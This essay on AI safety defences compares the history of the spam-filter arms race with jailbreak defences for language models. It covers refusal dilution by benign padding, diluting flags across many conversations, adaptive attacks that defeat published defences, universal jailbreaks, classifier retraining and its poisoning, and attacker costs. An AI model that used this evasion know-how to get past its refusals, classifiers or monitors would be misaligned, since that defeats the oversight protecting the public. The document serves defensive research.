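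But an account's history can be diluted as well. If the same user spreads his ten harmful conversations among 1,000, about 1.8% of his conversations are flagged, compared with 1% for an honest user. Counting flags instead of taking their share would still catch him, since harmless conversations can't erase a flag. But an honest user with 1,000 conversations would collect about ten flags by chance and also be sent to review. If the developer raises the limit for heavy users, the attacker can again avoid review by adding harmless conversations. The attacker can also open several accounts.

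Errors aren't independent in practice, which makes this worse for some people. A security researcher or a crime novelist may set off the same false alarm every week, and an account-level rule makes those alarms look like a pattern. The rule also requires the developer to keep records of conversations and link them to a person, even though many people tell chatbots things they wouldn't put in an email. A mail provider can learn a good deal about a sender from server addresses and complaint rates, but the record of a chatbot account is mostly what the user said.

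### When innocent text should count

Monotone filters seem to be based on a mistake about language, because context can make an alarming passage harmless. A training course for bank staff that quotes a fraudulent email contains every word of that email, so a monotone filter that blocks the email must also block the course. Any filter that added text cannot defeat has this problem.

Gimenez and colleagues prove more generally that any detector that withstands a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone classifier working on suitable features. The proof orders programs by the detector's own score, so it doesn't provide a way to find useful features. The detector can still use context, because it only has to withstand the changes in the set. In malware research, the set contains changes that leave a program as harmful as before, such as adding unused code. But a sentence added to a prompt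 can make a harmful request harmless, and changing the verdict for that reason isn't a successful attack.

Better features can also reduce the conflict. A monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without flagging every harmless app that has all the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues found that this affected 32% of the malware when the detector used only 10,000 features, and 3% when it used all of them. Words are poor features here because the fraudulent email and the course share so many of them. A feature that captures what the user wants done with the email would separate the two much better.

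Surrounding text should lower suspicion when it makes the answer less useful to an attacker. If the prompt asks which signs should make bank staff suspicious of the email, a good answer contains nothing an attacker could use for fraud. But if the writer claims to train bank staff and then asks for a more convincing version of the email, the answer is as useful to a criminal as it would be without the claim. Anyone can make that claim, so it deserves little weight unless the developer has confirmed it some other way.

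For the most dangerous requests, a developer could follow Incer and colleagues and add a second check that surrounding text cannot make more lenient. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whatever story comes with them, so the check loses little by ignoring the story. A toxicologist with a good reason to ask would get the same refusal as everyone else, unless she was willing to prove her identity.

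## How often must a defence be retrained?

A filter that ignores innocent words withstands any amount of padding, but it misses more ordinary spam or blocks more legitimate mail. Most filters therefore count innocent words in a message's favour, and spammers can find out which ones. Of the responses Lowd and Meek considered, only frequent retraining on recent spam worked. Once enough spam contains an innocent word, the retrained filter stops treating it as a sign of legitimate mail.

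Retraining works only if it happens faster than spammers can find new words. Lowd and Meek admitted that they were assuming and hoping it would.

### Relearning the good words

They split their 10,000 test messages in half. They padded the spam in one half with good words found by querying the filter, added that half to the 500,000 original training messages, and retrained the filters. They then tested the retrained filters on the other half. Good words had reduced the amount of spam the original filters blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. The retrained filters blocked at least 99.8% as much padded spam as the original filters had blocked without padding, and slightly more unpadded spam.

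The 5,000 new messages made up only 1% of the training mail, so Lowd and Meek gave them extra weight by including copies of each one. In an invented example, half of the training mail is spam, and "meeting" occurs in 2% of the ham and 0.2% of the spam, which gives it a weight of −2.3 in a naive Bayes filter. The new mail includes 2,500 padded spam messages, and "meeting" occurs in 6% of them. If the filter counts each new message once, the weight rises only to −2.05. With 20 copies it rises to −0.5, and with 100 copies to +0.4, so the word now counts against a message. Lowd and Meek tried between 1 and 100 copies and kept the number that worked best on their test mail, which may make the results slightly optimistic.

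A bigger limitation is that the test spam contained words from the same lists as the retraining spam. The experiment shows how well a filter recovers before the spammer looks for new words, and he may find them quickly. In more than 60% of trials, Lowd and Meek's simpler search found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries, and a spammer can test many words at the same time.

Webb and colleagues also tried retraining. Half of their training messages were normal, and the other half were spam camouflaged with passages of real mail and labelled as spam. Their filters got better at recognising camouflaged messages. Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much padding the training mail needs. They added 10 good words to half of the training spam, then tested the filters on mail in which half of the spam had 500 good words added. The recall of logistic regression rose from 0.567 to about 0.75, recovering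 a little under half of what it had lost to the attack. Naive Bayes recovered about a third of its loss. With 20 words in each padded training message, the filters recovered more.

Training on spam padded with ten good words can help against spam padded with 500, because each training message got its own random ten from a list of 1,000. Across 500 training messages, any given word on the list has a 99% chance of appearing at least once, so the filter learns about nearly the whole list. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that retraining helps only when new spam contains the same good words as the spam in the training mail, which nobody can guarantee. Their own best filter, which groups words by spam weight, didn't need this training. Its recall fell from 0.927 to about 0.88 with it, though it still beat the others.

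### What delay costs

The damage an attack does before the defence catches up is roughly the rate of successful attacks multiplied by the delay:

$$L\approx r\left(d+\ell+\frac{P}{2}+s\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of harmful messages that get through per hour, $d$ is the time until someone notices, $\ell$ is the time to collect and label examples, and $s$ is the time to train, test and deploy the new version. If the defender retrains every $P$ hours, newly labelled examples wait $P/2$ hours on average for the next retraining.

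The numbers in the following table are invented. A spammer gets 2,000 padded messages per hour past a filter. The provider takes 36 hours to notice, 12 to label examples and 12 to train and deploy.

| Retraining schedule | Average delay | Padded messages delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 144 hours | 288,000 |
| Daily | 72 hours | 144,000 |
| Hourly | 60.5 hours | 121,000 |
| Daily, with the attack noticed in 18 hours | 54 hours | 108,000 |

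Retraining daily instead of weekly halves the loss, but retraining hourly instead of daily saves only another 16%, less than the provider would save by noticing the attack in half the time. A defender should therefore retrain often enough that the wait for the next retraining is short compared with the other delays, then work on noticing attacks sooner.

Lowd and Meek's condition fits the same model. If the total delay is $D$ and the spammer needs $T$ hours to find new words after each update, the filter is exposed for a fraction $D/(D+T)$ of the time. With daily retraining in this example, that is 9% if finding new words takes a month and 99% if it takes an hour.

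The model assumes a constant rate. But when people share a jailbreak online, more of them use it each day, so more damage occurs in the last hours of a delay than in the first.

### Learning from a single jailbreak

Attackers had publicly broken many defences within hours of their release, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a classifier on machine-written variations of each new jailbreak. Huang and colleagues later poisoned this method.

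The researchers tested six kinds of jailbreak on three models that are now old, each protected by a separate classifier that checked prompts. For each kind, the defender started with one successful example and up to 1,000 variations on it. Further jailbreaks of the same kinds then succeeded 99.6% less often, and modified versions the classifier had not seen succeeded 93.6% less often. Refusals of ordinary prompts barely rose, though the classifier had trained on prompts from the same collection. Much of the improvement came from the variations, since jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time without them and 1.3% of the time when the classifier trained on all of them.

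Another method had a language model write text patterns for the system to block. The patterns stopped most further examples of the same jailbreaks but did much worse against modified versions. A spam filter that has learned only last month's good words has a similar weakness.

None of the six kinds of jailbreak depends on a large amount of harmless text, so it is unknown whether one example of refusal dilution would be enough. The experiment also measures the number of examples needed rather than the time, so it leaves out the delay before anyone notices a jailbreak. It assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. Peng and colleagues add that relying on fast updates alone may be inadequate when a single answer can do great harm. A mail provider can tolerate a few thousand extra advertisements while its filter catches up, but a developer can't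 let a model give out instructions for a nerve agent while its defence is retrained.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the detection of new attacks. Their classifier flags any prompt whose activations are far from those of its training prompts, then trains on the flagged prompts. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier.

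But harmful prompts don't have to look unusual. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past a commercial safety classifier. Two were kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard didn't flag these as unusual, so it never trained on them. Refusal dilution could cause the same problem, since most of a padded prompt is ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard also averages activations over the whole prompt before measuring how unusual they are, so padding may dilute the signs of novelty along with the signs of harm.

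*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that is updated after every five prompts. Many automated attacks revise a refused prompt slightly and try again. To counter them, a small model rewrites every prompt before the main model processes it. When the main model refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter so that the main model is more likely to refuse similar prompts. On Llama 3, the most successful of five attacks worked 99% of the time without a defence, 62% with a fixed rewriter and 36% with one that kept updating.

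An attacker who sends hundreds of nearly identical prompts can make such a system overfit to them. Kaneko and colleagues therefore weakened any update that pushed the rewriter in the same direction as earlier ones. Without this precaution, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often.

Using refusals as labels saves the time people would spend labelling prompts. But a jailbreak that works on the first attempt produces no refusal, so the system learns nothing from it. If the main model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt, the update can also reinforce the mistake. The system limits this by continuing to train on prompts people have already labelled.

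### Update times in practice

Ming and colleagues report how long updates take at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that has used their system since April 2026. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming a threat and assembling examples. The system then generates training data in about 5 hours, checks it in 3 and trains a new classifier in 6, which brings the total to about 16 hours. Some updates need another 8. Before they had the system, staff needed 40 to 90 hours for each threat and could handle three or four a month. In the system's first two months, 15 new threats appeared, about twice as many as staff could have handled, and the system dealt with 14 of them. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language that the models generating its training data handle poorly.

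The 16 hours start when staff receive the evidence, so they exclude most of the time it takes to notice a threat. One part of the system searches customer traffic for unfamiliar kinds of harmful content and alerts staff only after finding a cluster of at least 30 similar conversations. This threshold keeps out noise, but it would miss a method that one careful attacker uses a few times. Ming and colleagues keep the human check partly because it makes the system harder to poison.

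One episode gives a rough idea of the delay at a leading AI laboratory. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 1, 2026) reported that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique behind the US export controls on the models "in over 99% of cases". The report came 19 days after the models were withdrawn, which *Lawfare* (October 2026) dates to June 12. The classifier may have taken less time, because that period also included dealings with the government. The 99% applies to one known technique, and modified versions were harder to block in Peng and colleagues' tests.

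Skilled attackers can be much faster. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Against Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. An update that takes 16 hours would not meet Lowd and Meek's condition against attackers this fast. But these testers help the defender, because they find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic says that government testers built a system that automatically strengthens weak jailbreaks, and that the company is using one of the results to improve its safeguards.

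Finding a weakness early helps only if the developer then fixes it. In December 2026, a researcher alleged in *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek news site iGuRu.gr, that a jailbreak reported in July still worked and that Anthropic wasn't answering emails about such problems. If this one person's account is accurate, the jailbreak had gone unfixed for about five months after it was reported.

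Retraining also doesn't help when the classifier isn't running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that this gap lasted 11 months and covered roughly 400,000 exchanges a day. Contractors probably had little reason to seek help with weapons, so the rate of attacks may have been very low.

### Updating the model or a separate classifier

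Most of these systems update a small separate model instead of the main one, largely to save computing. Sangfor's classifier has 1.7 billion parameters and trains in about six hours on eight graphics processors. Kaneko and colleagues consider it impractical to keep updating a large language model during use, because training takes a lot of computing and can make the model lose other abilities.

A separate classifier is also easier to repair when an update goes wrong. Sangfor trains every new version from the same starting model, using all the examples it has kept, so it can discard a bad version and go back to the previous one. Keeping the old examples also prevents old attacks from working again. In Dalvi and colleagues' simulated contest, words that spammers had abandoned came to look innocent again. Sangfor's classifier scored an F1 of 96.7% on the first of six new threats just after training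 on it, and still scored 96.2% five updates later.

However, updating the classifier doesn't strengthen the main model's refusal. If harmless text dilutes that refusal, a padded prompt that gets past the updated classifier is as likely to work on the model as it was before. People who run open models on their own computers may not use a classifier at all. So developers still have reason to improve refusal in the model itself, even if they can do so only when they release a new version.

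Activation probes are small enough to retrain quickly, but retraining the main model changes the activations they depend on, so the developer may have to retrain the probes as well.

A developer can also set a stricter threshold during an update so that fewer attacks succeed. Anthropic gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a larger safety margin than those of its other models. A larger margin blocks some attacks that nobody has labelled yet, but it also causes more false positives.

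### When the padding sets off the alarm

Retraining can go too far. After Jorgensen and colleagues added 30 good words to each padded message in the training spam, adding good words to the test spam made it easier to catch. Such training can also make a filter block legitimate mail, as it did in Stern and colleagues' experiment.

In September 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan described an activation detector with a related problem. It flagged 78% of harmless prompts placed inside a jailbreak template until they added such prompts to its training data. The retrained detector still flagged every harmful prompt, with or without the template.

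The same repair worked on Llama and Mistral, where the original detectors had flagged all 100 harmless wrapped prompts. The original detector on RWKV-6, a model without attention, had flagged none. The repair failed in one part of Zamba2, a model that combines attention with a running state. A detector reading that part still flagged every harmless wrapped prompt after retraining, but one reading the model's attention output worked well. Developers therefore have to repeat this test for each model and each place where they read its activations.

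About half of the training data that Sangfor's system generates for each new threat is harmless text, either in the same form as the attack or on the same subject. After one such update, the classifier wrongly blocked 1.7% of harmless role-play prompts, down from 67%, and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. The balance between harmful and harmless examples also matters. For a threat involving gambling, the classifier wrongly flagged 8% of harmless prompts instead of 1.5% when Ming and colleagues kept more of the easy examples from the wrong class.

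A defence against refusal dilution would need long documents among its harmless training examples. If every long prompt in the training data is an attack, a classifier can learn to treat length itself as evidence of an attack.

Checking for such mistakes also limits how often a developer can safely retrain. Cunningham and colleagues compared the refusal rates of their classifiers over the first week of real use. A company that replaced its classifier every day would never have a full week of data on any version.

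Changing how a detector combines its scores can make some of this retraining unnecessary. Bosco and Srinivasan first averaged their detector's scores over the whole prompt. With the default threshold, it caught 81% of harmful prompts after they appended four harmless sentences, but only 6% after eight. With a lower threshold and no retraining, it caught all of them even after 256 sentences. But as padding grows, the prompt's average score approaches that of the padding alone, so a detector that flags harmful prompts however much padding they contain would probably also flag the padding by itself.

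Their better solution was to give a token more weight the more harmful it looks. The score for a harmful prompt then stayed at about 57, far above the threshold of 6, with up to 256 sentences added. A detector like this doesn't have to learn each new kind of harmless padding, but it may still need new examples when attackers find other ways to word the harmful request.

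## What decides who is ahead in the contest?

Microsoft built its first learning spam filter from mail that 20 users had sorted by hand. The filter worked for many months without changes because spam hardly changed. Once such filters were common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message, and it could train a new filter in about an hour. Even so, spammers adapted to some new techniques within a week.

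By then spam was an annoyance for most people and no longer a threat to their use of email, even though a defender who has to work this fast seems to be losing. Filters could still be beaten, so the explanation has to include what spammers paid and earned.

### Which tricks survived

In the early 2000s, spammers often hid suspicious words from filters instead of adding benign text to outweigh them. Some wrote the letters of "free" as numeric web codes, which a mail program displays as ordinary letters. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail used this trick. Legitimate mail almost never encodes ordinary letters this way, so the codes were evidence of spam, and by 2004 the trick had disappeared. Other spammers split words with invisible web tags. There are many ways to do that, some hard to detect, and this second trick's share of Hotmail's spam rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

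Pu and Webb studied the histories of spam tricks in 2006 and distinguished extinction, in which spammers abandon a trick, from co-existence, in which they keep using it although filters can detect it. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman later applied the distinction to 169,274 spam messages from a five-year period. A spammer who mails everybody has little reason to drop a trick that one filter detects, because it may still work on thousands of others.

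Spammers then moved the advertisement into a picture and surrounded it with innocuous text. This was a good-word attack in which the filter couldn't read the bad words, because software that recognises text in images was too slow for mail servers. When providers blocked pictures that loaded from the web, spammers embedded them in the message. They then altered each copy slightly to get past providers that matched known pictures.

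The contest also shifted from the content of messages to the machines that sent them. Providers blocked addresses known for spam, but most of these blacklists were updated only hourly. Some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was listed. Others rented botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, for as little as $3 per computer per month. Google's 2024 rules for bulk senders continue the shift towards evidence about the sender, and such evidence matters more now that language models can easily reword spam.

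Despite all this activity, spam may not have become harder to filter. When researchers ran old and new filters on old and new mail, around 2006, the age of the mail made no material difference. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks older. Spammers may have been rotating through tricks without making lasting progress, much as they did in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, also describe continual change in 5.1 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013.

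It is harder to establish how well the filters work, because the companies that run them own the best data. In 2007, Taylor and colleagues at Google reported that Gmail identified the overwhelming majority of spam and that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders. In 2023, Google said that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That is the company's own figure, and a provider can't easily count spam that neither its filter nor its users recognise.

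In 2008, outside researchers made a rare independent measurement by following one botnet's messages into test accounts they had set up. Few of the pharmacy advertisements sent to these accounts reached the inbox: about 7 in 100,000 at Gmail, 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about 130 in 100,000. The measurement covered one campaign over a few weeks, which isn't enough to rank the providers.

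### Twelve million messages for one sale

The same researchers also measured what the spam earned. They infiltrated Storm, a large botnet, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send 347.6 million of these messages, and mail servers accepted roughly a quarter. The links brought 10,522 visits from people, and 28 visitors tried to buy something.

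That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 orders would have been worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. The researchers estimated they observed about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have brought in around $7,000 a day. They stressed that other campaigns could do much better or worse.

A simple formula shows what a filter does to such a business:

$$\text{profit}=N\,(p\,r\,v-c)$$

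Here $N$ is the number of messages, $p$ is the share that reach an inbox, and $r$ is the share of those that lead to a sale. The spammer earns $v$ per sale and pays $c$ to send one message. He makes money only if

$$p>\frac{c}{r\,v}$$

A filter therefore only has to reduce $p$ below the point where the spammer breaks even, and in 2008 that point seems to have been close. Spammers who advertised for an online shop typically shared the revenue with it. If the sender kept half, he earned $3.93 per million messages. If sending a million cost him $1 (an invented figure), his profit would be $2.93. If filters everywhere let through half as much spam, his profit would fall to $0.97, and if they let through a quarter as much, he would lose money.

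Hiring someone else to send spam cost a little under $80 per million messages, about twenty times what the sender earned. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, since nobody paying that price could have profited from it.

InformationWeek's *Our Take* described how spammers can respond to better filters by sending more. If a filter lets through 10% of spam and the volume doubles, users receive twice as much. But in the formula, a larger $N$ helps the spammer only while each message still pays for itself. Botnets made that possible for years by lowering $c$. Spam rose from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, even as filters improved.

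Storm's spammers could also rely on badly protected mailboxes. The three big webmail services, which blocked nearly everything, accounted for only about a sixth of the addresses on Storm's lists. Many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection. Gmail's strong filters protected its own users without putting Storm out of business.

### Three banks

Filtering reduces $p$, but a defender can also reduce what the spammer earns from each sale. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, traced the companies that supported the advertised sites, and placed over 100 orders for drugs, replica watches and software.

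Domain names and web hosting were cheap and plentiful. One registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer it turned away could go to hundreds of others and buy names in bulk for under $1 each. Banks were much scarcer, and just three processed the payments for over 95% of the goods the spam advertised. A shop that lost its bank would have to find another willing to take risky customers, pay the set-up fees and wait days or longer, with no income in the meantime.

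Levchenko and colleagues didn't buy from every site and assumed that all sites in the same sales programme used the same bank. This held in their purchases with only two minor exceptions. Their result also applies only to spam that sells something by card. A phishing email that steals a password needs no merchant account, so pressure on banks would do nothing about it.

People also don't need a bank to benefit from a jailbreak. Someone who wants to build a weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment, and suppliers could refuse to sell to them, but that control lies outside the language model.

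### When one success is enough

If a filter lets through 1% of spam, the spammer loses 99% of his volume and probably most of his income. A person trying to jailbreak a model may need only one answer. With a success rate of $q$ per attempt and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who needs only one success has about a 95% chance of getting it within 300 attempts. The same defence that makes spam unprofitable delays this attacker by only an afternoon. When the success rate $q$ is small, the attacker needs about $3/q$ attempts for a 95% chance, so cutting the rate from 1% to 0.001% raises the number of attempts from 300 to 300,000.

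Real attempts aren't independent. The formula overstates the attacker's chances if he resends a prompt that has just failed, because it will often fail again. But he can also learn from each failure and improve, in which case the formula understates his chances.

Many harmful projects also need more than one answer. A person who wants help with a weapon would have questions at every stage, and if each took a hundred attempts, the whole project would take a lot of work. A universal jailbreak avoids most of that repetition because it works for most questions in a field. Its finder can also share it, so thousands of people can use it. This is why most serious tests of safeguards look for universal jailbreaks and measure how much effort it takes to find one.

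Each attempt to get past a model's refusal with benign padding costs more than a spam message, but too little to stop anyone with a serious purpose. At $80 per million, a spam message cost less than a hundredth of a cent. Suppose a provider charges $1 per million input tokens and an attacker pads a request to 50,000 tokens. Each attempt then costs 5 cents, over 600 times as much as a spam message. A business that needs 12 million messages to make one sale would collapse at that price, but an attacker who succeeds once in 300 attempts would pay $15 for that success.

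### What refusals and closed accounts change

A refusal gives an attacker the feedback that spammers had to get from test accounts, but newer models' responses provide less of it. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave, head of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, described OpenAI's practice of training models to respond helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part. Asked about explosives, such a model might list licensed pyrotechnicians. An attacker or his software can't simply look for the word "sorry" and has to judge whether the answer is useful, which may be the hardest step for someone without expertise.

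The developer can read the failed attempts and close the attacker's account. Suppose it does this after 20 suspicious prompts. At a success rate of 1%, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding before an account is closed, and he needs 15 accounts to make his 300 attempts. At $5 per account, that costs him $75. At a success rate of 0.001%, he needs 15,000 accounts, which cost $75,000. Closing accounts therefore adds little to a weak defence but makes a strong one much more expensive to defeat.

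This works only if new accounts cost something. Storm's computers were easy to identify, and a widely used blacklist eventually listed 81% of those that reported on their deliveries. Of those listed after receiving their orders, half were on the list within an hour and a half. The botnet kept going because its owners had plenty of other computers. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that banning accounts is similarly weak at present because resellers offer replacements. He said everyone he knows in China has an Anthropic account, although the company has blocked accounts based there. He suggests a minimum deposit, which would make replacement accounts expensive without requiring users to prove who they are.

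Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, remove this defence altogether. Their users need no account, and nobody sees how often they try.

### How bad is one failure?

An extra spam message wastes a few seconds, so a mail provider can judge its filter by its average performance. The harm from one jailbreak ranges from an insulting poem to help with a biological weapon. If a jailbreak would do little harm, a developer can judge its defenses much as a mail provider does, and blocking 99% of attempts is a good result. For the most dangerous requests, the average hardly matters, and the developer has to ask whether a determined person will eventually succeed.

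A jailbreak may also make the model's answer worse, as the fragmented questions did with Claude Opus 4. Gleave cited one group's finding that jailbreaking a model could reduce its accuracy by up to 92%, and more recent work at Anthropic that found the loss nearly vanishes in newer models. He concluded that developers shouldn't rely on this loss of accuracy for safety.

### The case for the attacker

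The broadest evidence that attackers have the advantage comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). It tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who change their methods to fit the defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but against these attackers most failed more than 90% of the time. The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of old attacks, which is like testing a spam filter only on last year's spam, or automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

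People did even better than software. More than 500 joined a competition to break the defences, and they succeeded in every scenario. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues compared the two directly, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time.

These results don't show how hard it is to attack a commercial chatbot. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In some tests the attacker also received the detector's confidence score, which a chatbot's user doesn't see. Only two of the 12 defences were aimed mainly at jailbreaks, but both failed nearly every time. The others dealt with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. Adding more detectors didn't solve the problem,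 though Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Government testers have found the same with commercial systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

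Refusal dilution may also favor attackers because developers do most of a model's later training on short texts. Gleave pointed out that covering long texts with hostile training examples gets exponentially harder as a model accepts more text.

### The case for layered defences

A defence may have become much harder to break even if someone eventually breaks it. The AI Security Institute compared two systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. The earlier system took less time because a publicly known method still worked on it, whereas the later one required a new method.

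Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute's six hours against GPT-5.5 in 2026 were no improvement. But the testers have also been gaining experience and better tools, so defences may have become stronger even if the time needed to break them has stayed the same.

In Anthropic's paid testing, Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if testers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

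| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Computing, oldest system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100 |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28 |
| Cascade starting with an activation probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |

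The counts are small. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, its testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate, which is firmer evidence of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards along the way, so some of the difference may come from those changes.

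The computing requirements in the last column may matter as much as the vulnerabilities. Spam filtering succeeded partly because checking a message took so little computing that filters could check every message. The newest system needs 3.5% of the computing that the oldest one did, so the developer can run it on everything while attackers have to work harder.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates attackers' effort in dollars. In its test, software combined known jailbreak techniques and tried them on four leading models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The software found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

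The $14,000 figure comes from a test that left out attacks that adjust the prompt after a refusal. The UK institute's experts had broken Fable 5's safeguards for single messages within hours, and Gleave himself said that a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in weeks. The figure is therefore best read as the price of an attack by someone with a budget and little skill, the kind of attacker that good spam filters defeat.

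After a decade of arguing that attackers would keep the advantage, Gleave now thinks defenders can win this contest. An attack on an image classifier needs to cause only one wrong label, but someone who wants detailed help from a model has to keep it cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. A model that reasons before answering also tends to write down the harmful thing it is about to do. Gleave isn't as optimistic about requests with both good and bad uses, especially in cybersecurity. Writing malicious software can look much like writing an ordinary driver, so a developer can't make its model refuse everything that resembles an attack.

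### Whom a strong defence protects

Defences have become much stronger only for some kinds of harm and some models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that testers at the UK institute needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. FAR.AI, which tests every leading open-weight release, has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

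This unevenness matters more for jailbreaks than for spam. Gmail's filter protects Gmail users even if other mail providers have no filter. Claude's safeguards are meant to protect other people from the user, who can take his request to another model. If Grok gives him an equally useful answer for $58, Claude's safeguards don't protect anyone from him, even though breaking them would cost $14,000.

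Defending a model does protect people while the best-defended models are also the most capable. It creates what the AI Security Institute calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when malicious people can easily use it. In that time, software companies can fix vulnerabilities and governments can prepare. The buffer ends when a poorly defended model catches up, which happens sooner as it gets cheaper to build a model with a given ability. Gleave put other developers three to six months behind OpenAI's most capable agents, and noted that many hospitals take more than a year to install a security update.
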